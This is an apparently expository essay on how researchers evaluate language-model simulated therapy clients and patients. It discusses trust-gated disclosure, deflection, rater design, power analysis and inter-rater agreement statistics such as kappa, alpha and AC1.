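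Every client starts with a score of 2.5. After each exchange, a model judges how the therapist's behavior affected the client, and the score stays the same or moves by 0.25 or 0.5. Respecting a client's wish to drop a subject raises trust, while pushing for disclosure or sounding scripted lowers it. An ordinary empathetic remark normally changes nothing.

Each item in the client's history has a trust threshold, a few topics that make it relevant, and a label for whether raising it too early causes visible discomfort. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 for Dana's poor sleep, 3.0 for her belief that she is letting people down, and 4.0 for her memory of a patient who died on her shift. If the counselor asks about the death in the first minute, the software withholds the memory and marks the subject as blocked, which makes resistance likely. The counselor has to raise trust by 1.5 points before Dana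 will talk about the death. That takes at least three large gains or six small ones, and the test sessions lasted only 15 turns.

In the 212 real sessions, gains in trust were frequent but small, and losses were rarer but larger. Sabour and colleagues wanted to copy this pattern, but the steps by which their trust score can change are the same size in both directions. Any asymmetry therefore depends on which steps the model selects when it updates the score.

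When a client resists, the software picks one of seven patterns based on the client's mood and usual ways of coping. The patterns cover three dimensions from a 1989 classification by Akira Otani:

- Quantity: the client says very little.
- Content: the client moves to another subject.
- Style: the client becomes defensive, for example.

An avoidant client with little trust is likely to give minimal answers, while one who feels misunderstood may start justifying themselves. In another of the seven patterns, the client agrees with everything without really engaging. A single reply of this kind can look like cooperation, so a rater would need several turns to recognize the pattern.

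A rater can check a scheme this detailed. If the software records the trust score at every turn, the rater can see whether Dana mentioned the death before the score reached 4.0. But this only shows whether the software followed its own rules, not whether real clients behave this way. Sabour and colleagues put that second question to human raters, who read the transcripts and scored PatientAct's clients above those of three other systems on both pacing and resistance.

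The pacing guidelines give the lowest score to a client who reveals everything in the first few turns or unreasonably withholds everything. The resistance guidelines give it to a client who agrees with everything. That criterion suits a guarded client, but if the expert wanted a client who is eager for advice, the model could follow every principle and still score 1 out of 5 on resistance. The resistance criterion, like the principles, needs a condition that states when it applies.

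PatientAct also has a rule that might hurt it with these raters. Its guidance for the model that chooses the client's behavior is that the client "naturally pulls back" after two or more cooperative turns in a row. Real clients may well do this, but a client who did it on schedule would seem scripted, which the guidelines count as a fault.

### When the client changes the subject

In one PatientAct session, the client is an elderly woman with signs of depression after criticism at work and conflict with her partner. When the therapist first raises something painful, she says, "Um, maybe we could talk about something else for now?" Three turns later she retreats again. By the tenth turn, after the therapist has respected both refusals, she asks for help understanding why she keeps second-guessing things.

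Her first deflection does badly on the general conventions because it gives almost no information, goes off topic and doesn't address what the therapist raised. But it is among the best replies in the session by the standards of counseling. A rater who averaged the two judgments would call it mediocre, which is wrong by either set of criteria.

Grice distinguished several ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. One is to opt out openly, for example by saying that one's lips are sealed. The woman does this when she makes it plain to the therapist that she won't continue.

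A speaker can also break a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for another meaning. In Grice's example, a guest at a tea party calls someone an old bag, and another guest replies that the weather has been delightful. The second guest implies that the first remark should not be discussed. If the counselor asks Dana about the patient who died and she answers that the hospital has repainted the break room, she may likewise be implying that she doesn't want to discuss the death.

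The third way is to break a maxim quietly, which can mislead the listener. A client who drinks every night may say they have cut down. The counselor might believe it, but a rater who has read the client's description will see a contradiction and could easily blame the model.

Dana's remark about the break room is the hardest case to judge from one reply, because a model that had lost track of the conversation could produce the same sentence. If she answers questions about everything else but changes the subject whenever the death comes up, she is probably avoiding the topic. If she also brings up the break room when the counselor asks about her bedtime, the model is more likely at fault. With PatientAct, a rater could check whether the software had blocked anything at that turn. For other clients, a useful follow-up question would be "Does anything in the description or the conversation give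 the client a reason to avoid this subject?"

A formula can't make this distinction unless someone builds it in. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) averaged three scores for its simulated patients. Relevance was the similarity in meaning between the doctor's question and the patient's answer. Faithfulness was adherence to the medical record and the requirements of the role. Robustness was high if the patient didn't reveal information the doctor should have to work for, such as the name of the disease. The conversations included trick questions that the patient was supposed to resist, so a patient who correctly withheld information could score higher on robustness but lower on relevance.

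Their own system scored highest on both relevance (0.76) and robustness (0.94), so the two don't always conflict. A patient who says "I don't know what it's called, it just hurts here" stays close to the question while giving nothing away, whereas a client who changes the subject moves away from the question. More similarity may not be better, though, since Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues found that human actors' answers were less similar to the questions than the models' were.

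### Does Roleplay-doh's safeguard work?

Louie and colleagues suggest relevance and succinctness as general criteria that GPT-4 may add in Roleplay-doh. These are close to Grice's maxims of relation and manner. With the full procedure, the share of awkward replies in a set of difficult cases fell from 15% to 2.5%.

GPT-4 tends to play agreeable, grateful clients and could invent criteria that suit them. Louie and colleagues therefore instruct it not to assume anything about how the client or therapist should act. For example, they rule out the criterion that the patient should be appreciative of the therapist's help, which would conflict with Dana's principle about doubting encouragement. They also require that added criteria not contradict the existing ones.

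But the same instruction gives an example of an acceptable criterion for replies that leave the therapist's question unanswered: "Answer all questions present in the message in the response." This is the rule about paired turns without exceptions, and it is an assumption about how clients act. Suppose the counselor asks about the death and Dana's draft reply is "Can we talk about something else?" GPT-4 could add the sample criterion, mark the draft No, and rewrite it so that Dana explains what happened. That would replace a realistic deflection with the kind of easy disclosure that experts complain about.

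The ban on contradictions protects Dana only if her creator wrote a principle about avoiding the subject. Her description may mention that she can't talk about it, but at this step GPT-4 gets only the existing criteria, the therapist's latest message and the draft. It gets the description and the earlier conversation at the next step, when the new criterion is already on the list. GPT-4 might then answer N/A, but the instructions make no exception for a character who declines to answer.

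GPT-4 doesn't see the earlier conversation at the first step, so it also can't tell whether a "Hi" is out of place. Louie and colleagues handled this at the second step with a fixed instruction not to start a new reply with a greeting if there is prior conversation, a rule that few clients would need an exception to.

A riskier fixed instruction is that the new reply should show the client's feelings indirectly instead of stating them. One counselor in the main study agreed that patients don't announce "I feel hopeless" but show it in how they speak. But some clients do name their feelings, especially once they trust the counselor, and PatientAct counts this as ordinary behavior. The ban on assumptions doesn't cover this instruction, because it applies only to the criteria that GPT-4 invents and not to those the researchers wrote into the prompt.

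The drop in awkward replies doesn't show that the safeguard is enough, because a frank answer to a direct question doesn't sound awkward. To see that the answer is wrong, a rater would have to know that Dana was supposed to be guarded. It would probably help to give GPT-4 the description at the first step, and to reword the sample criterion so that a reply passes if it answers the question or makes clear that the client would rather not.

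### Testing whether a client stays in role

In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) scored fit with the conversation separately from fit with the character. They tested VirCo, a simulated client for German-speaking students of online counseling. Experts wrote its seven characters using sources such as documented email counseling and public forum posts. One character, Lina, stopped using cannabis a week ago, but her husband still smokes it.

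The researchers prepared 164 test cases, each a conversation that ends with a new message from the counselor:

- 65 tested the character, including questions that the description doesn't answer.
- 45 tested the conversation, for example by repeating an earlier question.
- 54 contained something unexpected, such as a general knowledge question, unethical advice, rudeness, a very long message or garbled text.

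Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote one reply to each. Three people with academic backgrounds and GPT-4 then scored every reply twice, from 0 (fits) to 2 (doesn't fit). These are the shares that got a 0:

| Rater | Fits the conversation | Fits the character |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Rater 2 | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| Rater 3 | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 65.9% |

The three human raters averaged about 90% for the conversation and 86% for the character. According to the paper's text, the conversation figure was at least 88% for every human rater, which doesn't match Rater 1's figure. The raters agreed with each other much less than these similar percentages suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.46 for the conversation and 0.28 for the character.

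Both can be true because the human raters approved of nearly everything. Of the replies that at least one of two raters called coherent, both did so for more than 87%. If they had scored at random, at the same rates, the figure would still have been between 77% and 85%. They mostly disagreed about which replies were faulty, and a trainer needs to find those replies.

The scale probably made rating harder. For fit with the conversation, a 1 meant a basically coherent reply with grammar or spelling mistakes, so a correctly spelled reply that was only loosely connected had no obvious score. The criteria also ruled out abrupt changes of topic, so a rater who applied them literally would have marked down a guarded client for changing the subject.

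GPT-4 gave 30.5% of replies the worst score for fit with the conversation, while the three people gave it to between 2.4% and 7.9%. More than half of GPT-4's worst scores were for replies to the unexpected messages. It mostly justified its scores by citing the counselor's rudeness or irrelevant questions, although the prompt had asked it to judge only whether the client's message matched the conversation.

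Replies to the unexpected messages are also hard to judge because it isn't obvious what the client should say. When a counselor asks which river is the longest in the world, a client who names one has completed the question-answer pair, but a person in distress would more likely wonder why the counselor was asking. In another case, the counselor told the client to leave the chat if the counseling wasn't helping, and the client replied, "Okay, thanks for the help." The reply is polite and responds to what the counselor said, but all the raters found it lacking in emotion.

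In a second experiment, three raters with backgrounds in social science saw replies from eight versions of small open models side by side, sorted them by how well they fit, and ranked them. Vicuna did best and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Storing the 8-billion-parameter models at lower numerical precision, which reduces the computing resources they need, made little difference.

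Agreement rose to 0.60, which Rudolph and colleagues attribute to raters seeing several replies at once. That is plausible, but the task and the scale had also changed. The models are too old for the ranking to matter now. Each test is also limited to a single reply to a conversation written in advance, which using newer models wouldn't change. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that a client would slip out of role more often if the odd messages continued over several turns.

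## Who rates, what they rate and on what scale

Louie and colleagues collected two sets of ratings for the same 25 simulated clients. Adding expert principles raised authenticity ratings by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale when counselors rated clients they had created, but by only 0.31 points when other counselors rated them. Both groups answered the same question, but the creators had talked to the clients and knew which versions had the principles, while the other counselors read transcripts without knowing this.

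The result of a rating study depends on who the raters are, how much of the conversation they see, and what kind of answer they are asked to give.

### Creators and third-party raters

In the creator study, each of 25 counseling experts described a challenging client from their past. They talked for 10 minutes to a client that GPT-4 played from this description alone, and rated it. Then they spent 30 minutes with a second version of the same client, adding principles as they went, and rated that version.

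Five judges later read transcripts of both versions of the clients, in random order, which gave 125 comparisons. Creators and judges each rated six statements from 1 to 7. Louie and colleagues reworded two of the statements for the judges, who had never met the real client.

| What the rater judged | Creators, description only | Creators, gain with principles | Judges, description only | Judges, gain with principles |
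|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 | +0.80 | 5.32 | +0.31 |
| Stayed in role | 6.32 | +0.08 | 6.29 | +0.09 |
| Resembled the past case (creators) or typical clients (judges) | 4.80 | +0.76 | 4.91 | +0.49 |
| Mirrored the challenges of the past case (creators) or made support hard to give (judges) | 4.52 | +1.00 | 2.13 | +0.22 |
| Ready for use in training | 5.16 | +0.64 | 5.05 | +0.39 |
| Would recommend to novices | 5.76 | +0.52 | 5.03 | +0.38 |

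The gains in the creators' ratings were statistically significant for everything except staying in role, where both versions already scored near the top of the scale. The gains in the judges' ratings were significant for four of the six statements, but not for staying in role or making support hard to give.

The six statements cover role consistency, realism and usefulness for training, not whether the client followed its principles, so the gains are only indirect evidence of adherence. The creators' comments add a little evidence. One counselor said that getting real clients to share is "as challenging as pulling teeth." Some creators had written "not talkative" or "reluctant" in the description, but the client without principles was still forthcoming and cooperative.

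The creators set out to recreate challenging clients, but the judges gave these clients surprisingly low scores for making support hard to give, averaging 2.13 out of 7 without principles and 2.35 with them. Apparently, a client can remind its creator of a difficult case and still not be difficult to talk to.

The gains in the creator study can't be attributed to the principles alone. The version without principles always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings of the second. The creators also knew that the second version was the one they had just spent half an hour improving. Most of the extra time probably went on feedback, since the two conversations were similar in length, averaging 13.0 and 13.6 utterances. The second version also used the procedure that checks and rewrites each draft.

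Using judges who hadn't made the client removes most of the personal stake, but it doesn't solve all of these problems. The transcripts probably came from the creators' own sessions, in which case the counselor in the second conversation had already practiced on the same client. Creators could also rewind bad replies, so if the transcripts kept only the final replies, the judges didn't see some of the worst ones.

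The judges may also have guessed which version used the principles. The clients' replies averaged 177 tokens (words or fragments of words) without principles and 120 with them, and they were shorter with principles for 21 of the 25 clients. All five judges had taken part in the creator study, so they had seen how principles change a client. If each judge rated all 25 pairs, as the total of 125 implies, five of the comparisons involved a client the judge had created.

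The judges reported smaller gains than the creators did. On authenticity, the two groups rated the plain version almost the same, but the creators gave the version with principles 6.04 and the judges gave it 5.63. The creators may have been generous toward their own work. Only they knew the person the client was based on, so they may also have noticed real improvements that nobody else could see. Comparing creators with outsiders can't separate these explanations, because creators have both a stake in the work and knowledge that outsiders lack.

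In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients around a network of psychological causes, such as anxiety leading to avoidance and avoidance to isolation. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a client profile, then interviewed four simulators playing that client for about 15 minutes each. Each rater knew exactly who the client was supposed to be but hadn't built any of the simulators. The researchers randomized the order of the simulators and hid their names so that raters couldn't favor one by name.

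The raters used six criteria adapted from Roleplay-doh, on a five-point scale with a description of every level. SimAI got the highest average on four of them, including authenticity (4.60). It scored below the best rival on role consistency (3.87 against 4.47) and on challenge to the counselor. Li and colleagues suggest that its more varied behavior may have looked less consistent. One of the rivals was based on Roleplay-doh, but the raters supplied profiles instead of refining principles through feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how well expert-written principles work.

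The raters' experience also seemed to matter. Raters with up to two years of clinical experience found SimAI more challenging than more experienced raters did, and were more willing to recommend it to novices. The two groups gave similar ratings for authenticity, role consistency and resemblance to real clients. The groups were small, and Li and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory. If it holds up, it will matter most for judgments about training, and it isn't obvious which group's judgments are better. An experienced counselor knows what novices will face later, while a recent trainee may remember more clearly what a novice finds hard.

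### Lenient judges and strict ones

The 125 comparisons in the third-party study are not independent, because lenient judges rate most clients highly and convincing clients get high ratings from most judges. An ordinary paired t-test comparing the two versions assumes that each pair of ratings is independent, so it would overstate how informative the data are.

Louie and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model instead. It splits every rating into four parts:

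rating = level of that creator's client + leniency of that judge + gain from principles + unexplained remainder

Suppose a lenient judge rates Dana, the invented night nurse, 5 without principles and 6 with them, while a stricter judge rates her 3 and 4. The stricter judge's rating with principles is lower than the lenient judge's rating without them. Once the statistical model accounts for the two-point difference in leniency, both judges show a gain of 1.

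The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate level for each of the 25 creators' clients but treats the five judges as a sample from a larger population whose leniency varies. If every judge rates both versions of every client, the estimated gain is the average difference between the versions. The model mainly affects the uncertainty around that average.

It probably still understates the uncertainty, because leniency varies between judges in the model while the gain from principles is the same for all of them. The judges often disagreed about which version was better, so another panel could see a larger or smaller gain. Five people are also a small sample for estimating how much counselors differ.

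Louie and colleagues chose five judges using a power analysis, which estimates how likely a study is to find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. They took early ratings from two judges for each of 17 pairs of clients, estimated how much the ratings varied, and used those estimates to simulate the study repeatedly with panels of two to six judges. They assumed that principles would raise ratings by 0.52 points. With five judges, more than 80% of the simulated studies detected this gain.

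All six gains in the actual study were smaller than 0.52. By a rough calculation from the same assumptions, five judges would detect a gain of 0.31 only about four times in ten. Four gains were still statistically significant, perhaps because the final ratings were less noisy than assumed in the simulation. But the 0.22 increase in how hard the client made the counselor's job could be a real effect that five judges were too few to confirm.

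### A reply, a conversation or several

A single reply is the easiest thing to compare fairly. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three board-certified physicians compared two patient simulators in 41 dialogues. The baseline simulator had produced the whole history of each dialogue and only the patient's last reply differed, so any preference had to come from that reply. But the comparison didn't test whether the newer simulator could stay consistent with its own earlier answers, because it wrote only the last reply.

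Two physicians also read ten full dialogues. They found the patients' vagueness plausible, but noticed that some patients suddenly revealed a symptom late in the conversation or suggested their own diagnosis. A rater who sees only one reply might catch the self-diagnosis, but would need the earlier turns to see that the patient had passed up chances to mention the symptom.

A single rating at the end of a conversation doesn't show where things went wrong. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Couple Conflict*, asked for ratings during the session. They built a simulated couple in which Alex criticizes and makes demands while Jordan withdraws. Software moves the couple through six stages: greeting, raising a problem, escalation, de-escalation, sharing feelings directly, and wrapping up. They compared this couple with a plain version in which each partner's prompt had only a name,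 the scenario and a difficulty level.

Twenty-one licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with each version of the simulated couple, in random order and without knowing which was which. Every five minutes they filled in a short questionnaire that included a realism rating for each stage. Overall realism averaged 4.16 on a five-point scale for the staged version and 2.71 for the plain one.

The ratings by stage show that most of the difference came from the escalation stage. By the researchers' estimates, the plain couple's realism fell from 3.4 in the greeting to 2.6 during escalation, while the staged couple's rose from 4.1 to 4.3. A trainer who wanted to improve the plain version would know to work on the argument rather than the greeting. Rating by stage would also suit principles that apply only at certain stages, like the common one about being skeptical of help at first.

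Frequent ratings can influence the rater, though. Wang and colleagues didn't tell the therapists which behaviors they had built in, but asked them to rate how much the couple showed a pattern of demanding and withdrawing. After the first checkpoint, a therapist would know to look for it. Stopping in the middle of an argument to fill in a questionnaire also makes the session less like therapy.

Even these ratings covered five minutes at a time, and none of the therapists judged individual turns. The researchers used GPT-4o for that, and it rated Alex and Jordan as keeping to their assigned roles in 71% of 532 turns in the staged version. The figure was 5% of 329 turns in the plain version, where the prompts didn't assign the couple those roles. The 71% is therefore some evidence of adherence, but the gap between the versions mostly reflects their different prompts.

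Some faults show up only when a rater compares conversations. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes 16 interviews with simulated patients. One patient talked about past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others, and the patient's profile didn't mention it either way. None of the clinicians reported a factual inconsistency, but someone who had seen only one of those sessions couldn't have noticed the contradiction.

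Simulated clients can also be too alike. For *The Average Patient* (2026), researchers had 17 language models fill in questionnaires as psychiatric patients, mostly with a one-line prompt stating how severe the condition was. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often the person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Among people with total scores between 15 and 24, 47% to 62% reported all of the first eight symptoms, depending on which model they were matched to. The models reported all eight at least 99% of the time.

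Two answers from the same model also differed 3.0 to 8.6 times less than the answers of two real people with the same total. Each simulated patient might seem plausible alone, but a trainee who practiced on twenty of them would rarely meet someone who is depressed and sleeps well. To notice this, raters have to compare the simulated patients with one another as well as with their descriptions.

### Scales, rankings and yes/no questions

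Several recent questionnaires use one scale for questions with a definite answer and another for questions of degree. In *VeriSim*, raters answer yes or no when asked whether the patient mentioned a symptom that isn't in the record, said something medically impossible, or revealed a diagnosis only the physician should know. They use a 1-to-5 scale to rate how natural the patient sounded.

The two kinds of question can lead to different conclusions. The patients in the 16 intake interviews matched their profiles in 18 of 20 yes/no checks, but of the six clinicians who rated their realism, one chose "slightly", four "moderately" and one "very".

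Average ratings can also be misleading when the best score is in the middle of the scale. *VeriSim* has a difficulty scale on which 1 is too easy, 3 is appropriately challenging and 5 is unrealistically difficult. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3, although nobody thought the difficulty was right. The share of raters who chose 3 would be more useful.

Raters also need a way to say that they don't know. The rating form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) has a five-point scale and an N/A option that means "cannot judge", but in Roleplay-doh, N/A means that a principle doesn't apply. If the counselor encourages Dana and she types "sure", her principle about encouragement applies, but a rater may not be able to tell whether she is agreeing or being sarcastic. If a form uses the same label for both situations, researchers can't tell whether they need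 a different conversation or more context for the rater.

With an agreement scale like Roleplay-doh's, raters can express how good a client is, but two raters with the same opinion may give different scores, such as a 5 and a 6. Rankings avoid this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one can still put the same replies in the same order. But a ranking doesn't measure how good each reply is or how much better it is than the next, so one reply comes first even if all five replies to a message are bad.

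*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on the same material, though it was business advice, not role-play. Experts judged six models' answers to 413 management questions with five-point ratings, a checklist for each question, and a ranking. Claude Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in the ratings (4.14 against 3.91), but it came first in the rankings more than twice as often (49.5% against 22.5%). The rankings might matter more for choosing a single model, but the ratings are more useful for judging whether GPT-5.5 is good enough.

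The three methods put the models in nearly the same order. Experts agreed with each other most when using the checklists, which is promising for measuring adherence, since principles turned into questions also form a checklist. But the question writers made the checklists in Arnal and colleagues' study and listed what a good answer had to contain, while a principle such as "Doubt encouragement" leaves more to the rater's judgment.

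In a forced choice, the rater must pick the better of two replies and can't call it a tie. This can reveal a slight preference that the rater would otherwise not bother to report. But if the replies are equally good, the answer is random and still looks like a preference.

### Five replies to the same message

Louie and colleagues allowed ties when they tested whether their checking procedure improved GPT-4's replies. They took 40 turns from the main study's logs that showed one of the faults found in the pilot, such as dropping one of several principles or applying one where it didn't fit. Five versions of the system then replied to the same message:

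- GPT-4 with no checking
- the full procedure
- the procedure without rewriting principles as yes/no questions
- the procedure without the added criteria for general dialogue conventions
- a simple version that checked the draft against the original principles and rewrote it in a single step

Three expert counselors judged each case. They saw the replies in random order, with duplicates merged, and ranked them from 1 to 5 on consistency with the description and the conversation, then again on how well they followed the principles. They also marked each reply as awkward or not, then gave an overall ranking and a short reason. The majority view decided each comparison.

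The table compares the full procedure against GPT-4 with no checking. The percentages come from Louie and colleagues, and the counts and p-values are new calculations based on those percentages.

| Criterion | Full procedure better | Full procedure worse | Tied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle adherence | 14 (35%) | 2 (5%) | 24 | 0.004 |
| Consistency | 14 (35%) | 4 (10%) | 22 | 0.03 |
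| Overall | 12 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 22 | 0.24 |

The p-values are from a sign test, which leaves out ties and treats each remaining case as a coin toss. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would happen about once in 240 tries, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 6 about once in four. The improvement in adherence is therefore probably real, but the overall preference could easily be chance. Several cases may come from the same client, which would make even the p-value for adherence somewhat too low.

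This is the clearest evidence in the study that the procedure helps a model follow principles, but it doesn't show that experts prefer the resulting replies. The counselors often based the overall ranking on their own sense of what was realistic.

If the experts had been forced to choose in the 24 tied cases on adherence and had split them evenly, the result would have been 26 to 14. The sign test would then give a p-value of about 0.08, making a fairly clear result uncertain. The ties also show that the procedure's effect was limited, since it made no difference to adherence in most cases, even though the cases were chosen because something had gone wrong.

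The drop in awkward replies from 15% to 2.5% rests on very few replies, six out of 40 with no checking and one out of 40 with the full procedure. A sign test counts only the cases where the verdict changed. At best, five replies improved and none got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.06. If the one remaining awkward reply came in a case where GPT-4 had done fine without checking, six improved and one got worse, and the p-value is 0.13.

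The partial versions suggest what caused it. Without the added criteria, six replies were awkward, the same number as with no checking. Without the yes/no questions, three were awkward, the same number as with the simple version. This fits Louie and colleagues' view that the added criteria are what catch awkwardness, though the difference is again only a few replies.

The paper's abstract reports "30% improvements" in response quality and principle following. This figure appears to be the 35% win rate on adherence minus the 5% loss rate. It is a fair summary of 40 difficult cases, but a reader could easily take it to mean that replies in general became 30% better.

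Louie and colleagues also ran the comparison on 50 random turns. In 34 of them, all five versions gave the same reply, so the researchers recorded a tie without asking the experts. In the other 16, the full procedure won seven and lost two on adherence (p = 0.18), and won nine and lost two overall (p = 0.07). For consistency, the paper gives 15% wins and 2% losses, but 15% of 50 is seven and a half, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

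The experts found no awkward replies among the random cases, but they looked at only 16 of the 50. They would probably have seen at least one if more than about one in six replies in cases like these were awkward, but they could have missed a lower rate. The random cases are the better guide to an ordinary conversation with GPT-4, and they suggest that the procedure usually changes nothing and sometimes helps.

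### Scoring a client without seeing its profile

Raters who know what traits a simulated patient is supposed to have may read them into ambiguous replies. A recovery test guards against this by using clinicians who haven't seen the patient's profile. Researchers give the patient a profile with a known score on a clinical instrument, and the clinicians interview the patient and score it with the same instrument. If the patient conveys its symptoms accurately, their scores should match the intended one.

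In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, play four patients with depression who spoke through a synthetic voice. Two were cooperative and two were guarded. Their profiles used the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which has ten items, such as sadness, sleep and appetite, each scored from 0 to 6. The intended total scores ranged from 14 (mild) to 39 (severe).

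Five experienced clinicians each interviewed all four patients, for 20 interviews. Their scores rose and fell with the intended severity, and they largely agreed with one another. But on average, they scored each patient as more depressed than intended, and their totals were off by an average of 5.8 points. The paper reports an average excess of 0.52 points per item, but its averages for the four patients have a mean of 0.58, which fits the error in the totals better.

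An error of that size could move a patient into a different severity category. Bossio Botero and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data can't tell apart. Claude may have described symptoms more vividly than the intended scores warranted, which led the clinicians to round up. Or it may have written dialogue that wasn't precise enough to distinguish one level of severity from the next, and made the patients sound too ill.

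*The Average Patient* gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers told language models to be mildly, moderately or moderately severely depressed, their median PHQ-9 totals were 12, 17 and 21, all above the intended ranges of 5 to 9, 10 to 14 and 15 to 19. No clinician was involved who could have rounded the scores up. The comparison is indirect, because Bossio Botero and colleagues gave Claude a score for every symptom instead of one overall label.

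Those details probably help. In interviews described in *The Average Patient*, an AI agent that assesses patients chose the right range for about half of those given a real person's symptom profile, but for only about a quarter of those given just a severity level. A recovery test that used only severity labels could therefore make a good interviewer look bad. The test should also compare individual symptoms, since a patient can reach the right total with the wrong symptoms.

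The clinicians were much more positive once they had seen the intended profile. After submitting their scores, they got a chart comparing those scores with the profile, and then rated whether the patient's behavior had been consistent with it. They agreed at least somewhat for all 20 interviews, and chose "agree" or "strongly agree" for 19. Bossio Botero and colleagues warn that seeing the chart may have biased these ratings. A clinician who learns that a patient was supposed to score 14 can usually find a way to interpret the conversation as consistent with that score.

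The preprint *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) called the virtual patients' adherence to their profiles "strong" and the tendency to score too high "slight but systematic". The published version has the same main results but describes them more accurately, calling the adherence "reasonable" and the error "clinically meaningful".

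*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* describes the same kind of test with human performers. Three senior mental health experts wrote and played ten standardized patients, each with a reference depression score based on the script. Expert raters' total scores were almost perfectly reliable. People who know a condition well can apparently portray its severity quite precisely, so scoring someone who is acting doesn't have to produce a large error.

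A recovery test of this kind covers symptoms, while most of the principles in Roleplay-doh are about manner. The couple-therapy study comes closer to testing manner. Therapists who didn't know which version they were talking to rated how strongly the couple showed the pattern of demanding and withdrawing. They gave the staged couple 3.3 out of 5 and the plain one 1.5. The therapists noticed the behavior the designers had built in without being told it was there, even if the questionnaire gave them a hint.

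Li and colleagues train SimAI with an automated version of the idea. A second model reads the simulated conversation and reconstructs the network of psychological causes behind it. The score for how well this network matches the original combines precision (the share of reconstructed links that are correct) and recall (the share of original links that the model found).

Expert raters could do the same with principles. Suppose Dana has five principles, and a counselor who has never seen them reads several of her conversations and lists four rules she seems to follow. If three of the four are correct, the precision is 75% and the recall is 60%. The incorrect rule might be a habit of the model that her creator never asked for, which a questionnaire based only on her principles would miss. The two principles the counselor missed are harder to interpret, because Dana may have broken them or the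 situations they cover may never have come up.

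## Measuring agreement between raters

When two experts judge the same replies, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies on which they gave the same answer. That share can be high even when the ratings are poor. If a simulated client follows its principles in 99% of its replies, two raters who answer Yes every time without reading will agree completely and miss every failure.

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that correct for agreement by chance. They don't all define chance in the same way, so the same ratings can give a coefficient near 0 or near 1 depending on which one the researchers choose.

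### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same replies into categories, such as Yes and No:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the two raters would reach if each gave as many Yeses and Nos as they actually did, but at random. Suppose two counselors judge 100 replies by Dana, the invented night nurse. Each passes 90 and fails 10, and their answers match on 90. By chance, both would pass 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 82%. Their actual agreement is 8 percentage points above chance, and perfect agreement would be 18 points above it, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

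Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. The observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who match on a reply, averaged over all replies. For the expected agreement, Fleiss pools everyone's answers, squares the share that fell into each category, and adds up the squares. Every reply needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different replies.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

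α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same reply. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the study, whether of the same reply or different ones. Researchers choose the distance to fit the data. For unordered categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for scores it is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which each clinician rates only some of the material.

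All three coefficients can mislead when raters may also answer N/A. Suppose the counselor encourages Dana in only 2 of 20 turns, and two raters judge the principle about doubting encouragement. Both answer N/A on the other 18 turns. On the 2 turns with encouragement, one rater answers Yes both times and the other answers No both times. They agree on 90% of turns and their kappa is 0.47, although they disagree every time the principle applies. Agreement on whether the principle applies and agreement on whether the response follows it therefore need separate figures.

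### When failures are rare

If two raters each flag 5 of 1,000 replies as failures and no reply is on both lists, they disagree on 10 replies and agree on 99%. But two people flagging 5 replies each at random would agree on 99.005% on average (0.995² + 0.005²), so kappa is about −0.005. If the raters instead each flag half of the replies and again agree on 99%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.98.

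The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 partly to avoid this drop. It has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. For Yes/No questions, expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of No answers. With more categories, it is the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only when a reply is hard to judge, and that very lopsided answers suggest few such replies. In the example with 5 flags each, the expected agreement falls from 99% to about 1%, and AC1 is 0.99.

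| Replies each rater flagged | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% | −0.005 | 0.990 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 3 | 99.6% | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 495 | 99.0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first three rows, kappa is almost exactly the share of one rater's flags that the other rater also made, while AC1 hardly changes. Which figure is more useful depends on what the ratings are for. AC1 suits a developer who wants to know how often the client fails, since both raters put the rate at 0.5%. But the two raters flagged entirely different failures, which matters to a trainer who wants to find and repair them, and only kappa shows this disagreement.

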